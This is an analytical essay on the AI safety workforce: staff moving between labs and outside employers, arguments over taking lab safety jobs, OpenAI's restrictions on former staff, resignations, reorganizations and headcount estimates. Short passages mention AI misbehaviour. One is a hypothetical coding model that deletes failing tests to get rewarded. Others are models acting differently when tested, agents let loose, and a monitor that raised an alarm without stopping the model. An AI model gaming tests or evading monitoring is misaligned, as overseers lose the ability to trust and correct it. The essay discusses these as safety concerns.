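These cases don't show how often people leave outside employers for labs, because they don't include each employer's total staff or the moves that went unreported. Well-known people get announcements and news stories, while an engineer who leaves a small nonprofit usually gets neither. An employer's annual rate would be the number of people who left it for a lab that year divided by its staff. If an institute with 100 staff loses six people to labs in a year and hires four from them, its rate is 6% and its net loss is two people.

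### Professors and their students

Researchers have measured the movement out of universities more carefully, but for AI as a whole, not AI safety. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry's hiring of AI faculty had grown eightfold since 2006.

Gofman and Jin (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* that after AI professors left for companies between 2004 and 2018, students from the affected universities started fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors had tenure, came from top universities or specialized in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students learned less about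 AI.

The effect on the professors' own research is less clear. The working paper *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers who moved to industry were cited more at first, but the gain faded over time.

Applying these results to safety takes some guesswork. Starting a company is a different outcome from doing good safety research, and many newcomers to safety learn the work on fellowships rather than from a professor. But if few professors teach the subject, each departure could matter more. Safety students probably also lose knowledge when their teachers leave, but the size of the effect could be different.

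Anthropic has recently hired several prominent academics. They include the economists Chad Jones, who is on leave from Stanford, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and the computer scientist Jelani Nelson, who chaired his division at Berkeley, according to 新智元. None of them is known mainly for safety research. Their moves could reduce university teaching without taking anyone from the safety field, as could the move of any physics professor who stays at Anthropic after its Residency.

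### The case for letting them go

People who defend these moves reply that a researcher's work reaches more people from inside a lab. A good change to Claude's constitution, for instance, affects everyone who uses the model. Carlsmith says labs are also well placed to study frontier models and publish the results, show the public how models misbehave, and support regulation. He distrusts any version of this argument that depends on Anthropic acting at great cost to its business.

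The reply is strongest for work that ends up in a product. It is weaker for testing and regulation, where an outside body can influence several labs at once. A lab's wide reach also spreads its mistakes. Another difficulty, Irving writes, is that safety work in labs speeds up AI progress as well as making it safer. He often found the arguments for doing this work correct, but he was uneasy living with them from day to day.

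Defenders also point out that outside bodies can hire people whom labs have trained. Irving, Leung and Benton learned things at labs that an evaluator or government institute would struggle to teach, including how companies make safety decisions under commercial pressure. An employer that loses a researcher for three years may benefit overall if the researcher returns with that knowledge.

But people who leave a lab often join a different employer from the one that lost them. A small nonprofit may lose its only research manager to a lab, and a government institute may hire that manager four years later. In the meantime, the nonprofit's junior staff have no one to supervise them. Outside employers also need enough money and appeal to attract people back. Even METR, which pays some of the highest salaries outside the labs, has posts it cannot fill.

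## The view that lab safety jobs are too insecure to rely on, and the labs' answer

People who distrust lab safety jobs often make two claims at once. The moderate one is that the field should not depend on these jobs, because a lab can end, shrink or redirect a safety team whenever the team's work conflicts with the business. The strong one is that people should not take these jobs at all.

The moderate claim does not imply the strong one. A researcher could sensibly take a lab job that lasts only two years if she learns a lot and can find work afterwards. The field faces more risk than she does, because a lab could cut fifty such jobs in the same week and nonprofits could not hire fifty people at once. The strong claim also does not depend on insecurity, since Joe Rogero's case for it in a 2025 essay would apply just as well to a lab job guaranteed for life.

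### Joe Rogero's case for staying away

Rogero wrote for software engineers who had asked him whether they should work at a frontier lab, and his answer is always "No". He believes that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, that none of them is on track to control systems smarter than people, and that the result could be human extinction. He argues that his answer also applies to engineers who plan to do only safety work, because most safety work at labs either helps the labs build more powerful models or gives them an excuse to build them.

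He doubts that one more safety researcher would improve the odds much, since labs put far more effort into making AI powerful than making it safe. He also thinks newcomers cannot realistically slow a lab down from inside. In the comments he added that even if Anthropic's alignment researchers advised against training the next model, the company could not follow that advice for long.

His second argument is that a lab's incentives distort the judgment of the people who work there and steer their research towards whatever helps the next product. Training models on human feedback, for example, was a safety technique that also made chatbots marketable. Developers can even come to treat tests for dangerous capabilities as targets to improve on. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned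 in February 2026 and wrote in a letter that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This fits Rogero's argument, but the letter is weak evidence for it because Sharma did not say why he was leaving.

Rogero's third point is that a lab researcher who makes an important discovery may have signed a confidentiality agreement, so nobody outside the company can use it. He is also sceptical of joining a lab to raise the alarm in an emergency, because labs will probably limit the most sensitive information to senior staff, and someone who goes public once is unlikely to see any more of it. He would rather send engineers to policy organizations, government institutes or nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research.

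The commenter with the best reply accepted that one person's effect is small but denied that this matters. If the labs had even a 20% chance of making superhuman AI safe, the commenter argued, someone who raised it to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. If failure would kill everyone alive, an extra 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives on average.

Another reader answered that the new employee might also speed up AI progress, leaving nonprofits less time to solve the problem. He calculated that if nonprofits would otherwise have an 80% chance of solving it, joining the lab does net harm once it lowers their chance by 0.0025 points, a quarter of what the lab gained. The figure is correct if success by either group is enough and their chances are independent. The lab's gain then matters only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, while the nonprofits' loss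 matters in the 80% of cases where the labs fail. But the result depends heavily on the high chance assumed for nonprofits. If their chance is only 20%, the same as the labs', the harm has to reach 0.01 points to cancel the gain.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the two readers had a more basic disagreement about the labs. The first expected successful safety work to look like ordinary AI research, which labs are well equipped to do, while the second thought labs were only pretending to try. Still, the exchange shows that the strong claim is incomplete. The small effect of one researcher is no reason to refuse a job, so Rogero also needs to show that taking it does harm. That depends on how much the particular safety job speeds up AI progress, which is probably different for someone who improves training methods than for someone who tests whether a model can help build a weapon.

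When commenters objected that labs still have to adopt outside research, Rogero replied that a lab's other engineers could apply published methods if the methods were good enough. That seems optimistic for methods that need months of adjustment to a particular model.

### What people may say after they leave

Until May 2024, OpenAI restricted its former staff far more than ordinary confidentiality requires. It asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

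Vox made the terms public in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise not to criticize the company unless the promise was mutual.

The change freed people to give their opinions, but they still had to keep the company's secrets. Kokotajlo remained under a confidentiality agreement even though he had never signed away his right to criticize. Rogero's worry about trapped findings therefore still applies, but there is now less reason for the related worry that the public will never hear from unhappy staff.

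Current employees may also keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026. They then wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which said that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts because they no longer knew what was allowed.

### David Robinson's resignation

The most detailed recent criticism by a former member of OpenAI's safety staff came from David Robinson, whose essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the rules for handling severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety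 reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argues that this approach is bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures get bigger as the systems get more powerful. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

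His main example is the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI accidentally let a group of AI agents loose. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, says that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards but that they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand.

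Robinson wants frontier labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning. His reason, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, is that "the occasional and inevitable human error" should not be able to cause a disaster. Yet he could not recall a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He proposes that AI companies draw on much more of that experience, and that they wait to build significantly stronger systems until scientists know how to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching.

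The comparison works well for the alarm that did not stop the model, because an engineer from either industry would recognize that a backup was missing. It works less well for a model that behaves differently when it detects that people are testing it. Nuclear engineers can design against a meltdown because they understand how it happens, but AI researchers don't yet have comparable knowledge of their models, as Robinson concedes in the second proposal.

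An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers.

The essay is mixed evidence for the moderate claim. OpenAI did not abolish Robinson's job; he chose to leave. His part of the company was still recruiting on September 10, when he was advertising for a "safety transparency editor", but he left within a month of that date. His complaint is that safety staff could not make the company careful enough, because everyone was too busy with the next launch to consider major changes. He concluded that the pressure for safety has to come from outside. If he is right, the field needs strong outside employers even if the labs never cut safety jobs.

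Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A lab can weaken a safety team in this way without cutting anyone's job or salary.

### The case for working inside model development

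OpenAI's leaders defend the changes to their safety teams by arguing that safety work has more effect inside the groups that build a model than in a separate team that reviews it at the end. When the company broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that month that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

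*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave a similar rationale in July 2026, when it merged safety with research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. According to 新浪网's *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to a research vice president.

The argument is strong because training shapes much of a model's behaviour. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and it learns to pass by deleting the tests it would fail. A safety researcher on the training team might notice in the first week and change the reward. A reviewer who gets the finished model three months later can ask for it to be retrained, add a filter or recommend a delay. Each of these is more disruptive than changing the reward early,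 and the company may already have promised customers a launch date.

Some problems are also hard to diagnose from outside the training process. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. Korbak's work at OpenAI included finding out why this had become harder with the company's Astra models. A reviewer could detect the problem in a finished model, but someone who can see how the training changed can trace the cause much more easily.

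Embedding also answers part of Robinson's criticism. If safety staff cannot influence a company that is always rushing to the next launch, it may help to put them with the people who make launch decisions.

It does not remove the need for a separate check, though. In the week that Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin. That counts against Rogero's view that safety concerns cannot hold a lab back, at least for one launch. But the decision rested on tests of a model that was nearly ready for release, and supporters of embedding consider such late review less useful. A researcher who has spent six months on a model, and whose manager wants it released, is badly placed to decide alone whether it is safe. Nuclear plants have both engineers who design for safety and inspectors who do not answer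 to them.

OpenAI also keeps some separate oversight through the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, joined that board in September 2026. The board's safety committee has the final say on safety decisions and can stop a launch, but it employs very few people, so it does little for the job market.

### Harder to count and easier to redirect

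Embedding safety researchers in other teams makes safety jobs harder for outsiders to see. For example, three safety researchers on a training team might each spend 80% of their time on safety in January but only 30% in June, because a product deadline is close. The lab would still employ the same three people with the same titles, but its safety work would have fallen from 2.4 to 0.9 full-time equivalents without a dismissal, a reorganization or a news story.

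A named team offers some protection against this. Its manager can object when people lose time for safety work, and journalists notice if the team disappears. The protection is limited because outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

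Embedded staff can also move towards safety without anyone outside noticing, as when Anthropic temporarily took some researchers off model training in 2026 to work on safeguards. So a lab that has dissolved a team may be doing more safety work than before or much less. It could show which by publishing, every six months, how many full-time equivalents it devotes to safety and how often safety staff delayed or changed a launch. Without such figures, its assurance that safety is now part of everyone's work is almost impossible to check.

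Embedding probably makes a safety researcher's salary more secure but makes them less likely to keep doing safety work. Someone who knows how to train frontier models can easily find another well-paid job, often at the same lab. The same skills also make it easy for a manager to move them to product work. Rogero's warning about incentives applies most strongly here, since each small step towards product work will look reasonable at the time. An applicant for an embedded post could ask who decides how much of the job is safety work, and what happened the last time that work conflicted with a deadline.

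## How much of the safety workforce the labs employ

The larger a lab's share of the world's safety staff, the more closing its safety team would affect other employers. Estimates of the labs' share range from about a tenth of the field for three labs together to more than half for Anthropic alone, mostly because the people making them counted different things.

The percentage of all safety staff who work at a lab is easy to confuse with the percentage of the lab's staff who work on safety. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 200 of them in safety, and the whole field has 1,000 people. The lab employs 20% of the field, although only 4% of its own staff work on safety. The 20% shows how much the lab can affect the job market, while the 4% is a better guide to its priorities.

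### Counting employer by employer

The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the safety staff at each of over a hundred organizations. Its estimate for the whole field is about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 105 of the about 1,100 people on this list, or a little under 10%. Anthropic has 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, which together make up 14% of the technical total. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have another 10 in governance. Britain's AISI has 50 technical FTEs, more than any of the three labs.

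The author looked at LinkedIn and each organization's staff page and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". This should work fairly well for a nonprofit that names its twenty employees on its website, but it works badly for a company with thousands of staff. For the labs, the author relied partly on research agendas and papers, and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Someone who spends all day blocking jailbreaks and never publishes could easily go uncounted. The author also listed no governance staff at Anthropic, although Holden Karnofsky, who works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, had already joined.

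One reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the author agreed that they might be underestimates, because both companies had been growing rapidly. The author also said that one weakness of the method is that a lab may have many people who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

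A third reader pointed out that the author's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. An undercount changes the labs' share only if the list missed a larger fraction of the people at some employers than at others. If it missed half the people at every employer, the labs would still have about 10% of the field, but if it missed 300 people at the three labs and 100 everywhere else, the labs' share would be 27%. The list fairly clearly understates the labs' share, because the method suits small organizations better than large ones, but nobody knows by how much.

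### Counting inside the labs

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (March 2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that all the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%.

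Some labs are far from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If the 373 includes both figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

Olson calls her count "a rough estimate". According to Mentat, she did not define "safety" or say how she counted. Her total may or may not include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, people who enforce the rules for users, or policy staff.

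Her 3.4% is the share of lab staff who work on safety. Estimating the labs' share of the safety field also requires a count of safety staff elsewhere. The 2025 list has about 1,000 FTEs outside the three big labs, so the labs' 373 safety staff would be about 27% of the field. Only about 520 of the FTEs outside those labs are technical, so if all 373 lab staff did technical work, they would be 42% of the technical field. These percentages are only a rough guide because they combine two people's counts from different dates.

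Anthropic said in July 2026 that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, which presumably means at least 200. Olson's count implies only 130 at Anthropic, if Google DeepMind had 40 of the 170 people left over. Anthropic may have hired quickly between March and July, or it may count kinds of work that Olson left out. The second explanation seems likely to account for at least part of the gap, since Anthropic was advertising its 32 misuse jobs at the time.

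### One lab under two definitions

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff show how much the definition can matter. The 2025 list counts 25 people across research and governance, while Mentat's estimate is about 200. The two figures are at most a little over a year apart, so hiring is unlikely to explain most of the eightfold difference.

The table uses the first figure for a narrow definition and the second for a broad one. The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that a broad definition would double the count at all other employers.

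| Definition | OpenAI's safety staff | Safety staff elsewhere | OpenAI's share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow everywhere | 25 | 1,079 | 2% |
| Broad at OpenAI, narrow elsewhere | 200 | 1,079 | 16% |
| Broad everywhere | 200 | 2,158 | 8% |

The second row is misleading because it counts OpenAI's staff broadly and everyone else's narrowly. This makes OpenAI look like a major employer, while in the first row it looks like a minor one. Such mismatches are easy to miss because the figures for a lab and for the rest of the field usually come from different people. The 27% calculated from Olson's count may have the same flaw. If a definition as broad as hers doubled the numbers outside the labs, the labs' share would fall to about 16%.

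A broad definition probably would not double the numbers everywhere, because nearly everyone at a small safety nonprofit already counts under the narrow one. A lab has millions of users, so it also needs people to enforce its rules, investigate abuse and train models to refuse dangerous requests. The *Google Deepmind* entry in an online review of safety research shows where the line could fall. It lists teams for interpretability, for supervising AI systems with help from other AI systems, and for preventing loss of control, which almost anyone would count. It also lists a mitigations team, whose work includes banning users' accounts, a job that might also exist at an internet company with no interest in AI safety.

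Even people inside a lab find it hard to say who counts as safety staff. In the discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 post about the company's work on severe risks, a reader asked how many people were on the teams it described. The reply was that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible. That range excluded staff who worked on the safety of present-day products.

The right definition of the field depends on who is asking. The narrow definition suits a graduate who wants to do interpretability research, while someone leaving a nuclear weapons laboratory would need the broad one. But the broad definition also has to include government analysts who study how AI could help people build weapons. None of the estimates that give the labs a large share clearly includes these analysts, so those estimates may overstate the labs' share of the broader market.

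### What talent-weighting does

The highest estimate comes from a forum argument about how closely Anthropic is linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good. Many AI safety researchers belong to the movement. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employed more than half of its "talent-weighted" safety people. Another doubted this, especially if the figure included non-technical people. The first commenter then put the share at around 55%, based on spreadsheets they had made over the years and discussed with others.

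Weighting by talent means counting some people more than others. Suppose Anthropic employs 40 safety people and everyone else employs 100, so Anthropic has 29% of the total. If the person making the estimate thinks each of the 40 is worth three of the others, the weighted totals are 120 and 100, and Anthropic's share rises to 55%.

Weighting the headcount by talent makes sense because a simple count treats losing a scarce research supervisor the same as losing a junior employee. But the weights are one commenter's opinion, and the commenter did not publish them. They may also be partly circular, because people often treat a job at a top lab as a sign of talent, and weights assigned that way would raise the labs' share of the total.

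The commenter added that a plain count of full-time safety employees also put well over half of them at Anthropic, but thought this was an overcount. It almost certainly was, at least for the field as a whole. The 2025 list has 1,064 FTEs outside Anthropic, so Anthropic would need about 1,300 safety staff to have 55% of the total. That is a quarter of its workforce and hard to reconcile with its own figure of "hundreds". The 55% can still be right for the smaller group the commenter had in mind, which leaves out academics, civil servants and others with no connection to effective altruism.

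A list of names supports the narrower claim. When someone suggested that METR had used up a lot of the field's talent, Beth Barnes, who works there, named from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had earlier spent years on technical safety. Of these, 21 had been on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked at universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there were probably about as many again whom she was less sure of. Barnes was defending METR, so she had a reason to stress how many people Anthropic had hired, but a list of names is easier to check than weights are.

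Her list covers people's past work, so it does not show how many of them do safety work now. It includes several of Anthropic's founders, who also help run the company. Even so, it makes the 2025 list's figure of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic look too low. If most of Barnes's 30 still work on safety, that figure would include few people who learned the subject at the company.

Anthropic therefore probably employs a large share of the most experienced technical researchers, but well under half of everyone in the field. Its share of experienced researchers matters most to an evaluation organization looking for a research lead. A policy group or university department competes with Anthropic for a much smaller share of the people it might hire.

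### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's total staff is much easier to trace than its safety staff. The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Fortune later wrote that Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023. The higher figure fits better with Dario Amodei's account from November 2024, as reported by the company-profile publisher Contrary Research. He said that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, and had then deliberately slowed its hiring to keep standards up.

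The slowdown did not last. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing Anthropic's IPO filing, reports that the company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, an outside estimate by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, suggests that much of this growth came in 2026, with staff rising from 1,929 to 4,747.

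The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety but do not mention safety staff, and EconoTimes reports only a companywide headcount. The best public figure for safety staff is still "hundreds", which could mean anything from 200 to 900 people. That would be between 4% and 17% of Anthropic's September staff.

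### More people, smaller share

A lab can hire many more safety staff while they become a smaller share of the company. Imagine that a third of Anthropic's 85 employees, or 28 people, worked on safety at the start of 2023, and that 300 did in September 2026. Its safety staff would have grown more than tenfold, but their share of the company would have fallen from 33% to 6%.

Those safety figures are invented, but safety's share of staff has probably fallen. Nolan reports that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Fortune later put the company's staff at about 2,300 and said it was hiring "an army of salespeople, customer support engineers, and marketing" staff. The number of safety staff would have had to grow 62-fold since the start of 2023 to keep the same share.

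Safety's share of OpenAI's workforce may also fall without the company losing any safety jobs. Mentat notes that, three days after Olson's column, news reports said OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost half.

People who welcome lab growth and people who distrust it can therefore cite the same company as evidence. Job-seekers benefit from the extra posts whatever the rest of the company does. But safety staff who were once a third of a small company may have less say as 6% of a large one. Five people familiar with Anthropic, three of them former employees, told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Their accounts do not show that anyone cut safety work.

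Google DeepMind is the only one of the three labs with published growth rates for a safety team. The 2024 post said that the team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far in 2024. The person who calculated these rates made an arbitrary choice about who counted as part of the team, but expected other choices to give similar results. If so, the rates are more reliable than any single headcount. Together they mean that the team almost doubled in less than two years. If it had 40 people when the post appeared, it had about 21 at the start of 2023 and had added about 19. A team of 30 would have added about 14, and a team of 50 about 24.

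Google DeepMind's share of technical safety staff almost certainly rose in 2023 and 2024, though from a low base, because its safety team grew faster than the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and an earlier estimate by the same author put the number of technical safety FTEs at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, a rise of 26% a year. Some of that rise came from adding organizations that the earlier estimate had left out, so the field's true growth was probably slower.

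A later recruitment notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, described plans to hire mostly engineers at first and a more even mix of engineers and scientists later in the year, but gave no numbers. The reader who put the team at more than 40 in 2025 may have been counting growth since the 2024 post, or may just have defined the team differently.

The 2025 analysis cannot fill this gap for any lab. Its author assumed that each organization had always been as big as it was in 2025, so the model includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The author acknowledged that this made the early totals too high. The assumption also means the graphs cannot show whether the labs' share of the field has risen or fallen.

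### A small share of staff, a larger share of new jobs

Even if the labs employ only a tenth of the field, they can have a disproportionate effect on job-seekers, who depend more on new posts than on existing ones. Suppose the labs have 100 safety staff and everyone else has 900. If the labs grow by 40% in a year and the others by 10%, the labs add 40 jobs and the others add 90. The labs, with 10% of existing jobs, would then account for 31% of new ones. If they stopped growing the next year, almost a third of the new jobs would disappear, even if no lab dismissed anyone.

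The labs' influence over new jobs therefore depends on their growth rate as well as their size. It could shrink quickly if government institutes or nonprofits expanded, even if nothing changed at the labs.

### The figures that would settle it

Each lab could publish, for the same day every year, its total staff and how many work mainly on each of alignment and interpretability research, dangerous-capability testing, misuse safeguards, safety policy, and security. It could also report, in full-time equivalents, the work of staff who spend only part of their time on safety. Readers could then choose which categories to count. For example, a graduate could count only alignment research, and an official worried about biological weapons could count testing and safeguards. Anthropic already reports its total headcount to investors, so it would need to add only a few lines.

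A lab might relabel ordinary security engineers or customer support staff as safety workers. Publishing a short description of each team would make that easier to spot, and an independent evaluator could confidentially check a sample of job descriptions.

Calculating the labs' share of the safety workforce would also require nonprofits, universities and government institutes to count their own staff in the same categories, which many have never done. The large funders could arrange much of this by asking every organization they support for the same numbers once a year. Outside employers would benefit most if each lab also reported how many of its new safety staff came from other safety employers, transferred from elsewhere in the company, or were new to the field.

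## Whether reorganizations remove safety jobs: OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has repeatedly and publicly reorganized its safety staff, so its record is the best available test of whether people lose their jobs in such changes. Since 2023 it has disbanded three groups that worked on the dangers or long-term effects of AI, and it has put its safety teams under its research leadership. The Financial Times reported that it also disbanded a fourth group, but OpenAI denies this.

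Journalists covering these changes mostly reported that the members moved to other teams. That leaves open whether they kept doing safety work and whether OpenAI replaced those who later resigned.

| Group | Dates | Known size | What happened to the staff | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | OpenAI reassigned them within the company | How many kept doing safety research |
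| AGI Readiness | Ended October 2024 | Not published | Economists moved to the new chief economist, the rest to various teams | Which teams, and what they did there |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | OpenAI moved them to other teams | Whether their new work concerns safety |
| All safety teams | Merged with research in July 2026 | Not published | They got a new boss | Whether OpenAI refilled every senior post |
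| Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still going | Not published | Leads for each subject report to the head of safety | Whether they still form one team |

### Superalignment and the computing pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had been running the company's alignment research. Most of the previous alignment team joined the new one, according to a tweet by Leike cited in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Because these people already worked at OpenAI, counting every member of the new team as a new safety job would overstate the growth.

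OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to this. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews.

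One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant several things:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year, adding up to 20%
- 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year

The team lasted a little over ten months. By then, OpenAI would have owed it about 4% at 5% a year, or less than 2% on the last reading. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI was behind on the most lenient schedule. But OpenAI ended the team with more than three of the four years left, so on any reading it never gave the team the full amount.

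The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the five are right, the team's resources depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company. A researcher considering a similar job would then want to know who argues for the team when managers set the budget, and what happens if that person leaves.

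Both leaders left in the same week of May 2024. Leike then criticized the company in a series of posts, which CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* quotes. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research, but that he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. He added, "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness, safety and the effects of AI on society. He objected to OpenAI's priorities and use of resources, but did not accuse it of cutting safety jobs.

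Kahn reports that OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it had begun folding the team's work into its research groups "weeks ago". If so, the reorganization began before the leaders left, and their departures did not cause it.

Superalignment's members kept their salaries, but their work may have changed. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by describing their safety plans. Kahn understood them to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful ones safe. That was a shift away from Superalignment's original subject. Researchers who specialized in controlling future models therefore had less reason to apply, though OpenAI still had plenty of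 work for those who could test current ones.

### Losses without a layoff

OpenAI may have lost more safety staff to resignations in 2024 than to the end of the Superalignment team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. He said only about 16 remained and described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up".

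Kokotajlo no longer worked at OpenAI, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for the second number. His figures are also hard to reconcile with Kahn's. If the Superalignment team alone still had 25 people in mid-May, a total of 16 in August would mean that at least nine of them had left or moved to other topics within three months. Kokotajlo may also have used a narrower definition that excluded some of the 25.

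Even if Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI did not necessarily lose 14 posts. It could have hired other people to do the same work, hired for other kinds of safety work that he would not have counted, or let the posts lapse. Nobody has published the hiring figures that would show which happened.

A reorganization can also cause resignations, which a count of layoffs would miss. For example, someone who joined to work under Leike on superhuman AI might accept a transfer in May, then leave in July because of the reorganization.

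### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could cope with increasingly powerful AI. Miles Brundage, its leader, announced in October 2024 that he was resigning after more than six years and that the company was disbanding the team. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage said the company would distribute the others among different teams, but he did not say which ones. Some of his projects went to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI was then setting up.

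Brundage said he was leaving because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too strict, he wanted more independence, and he thought he had done much of what he came to do. These reasons don't explain why the team had to end. The company's spokesperson praised his plans for policy research outside industry but, in the statements that CNBC and Meyer quote, gave no reason for breaking up the team.

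Its work had been shrinking for some time. Brundage used to work on safety testing methods and present-day AI governance as well, but by the end his job covered only the arrival of superhuman AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired several senior people from politics and government. Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, and Chris Lehane, a political operative, took over some of the nearer-term policy work. Chatterji, who then took over the economists, had advised two American presidents. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have finally led Brundage to leave. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions.

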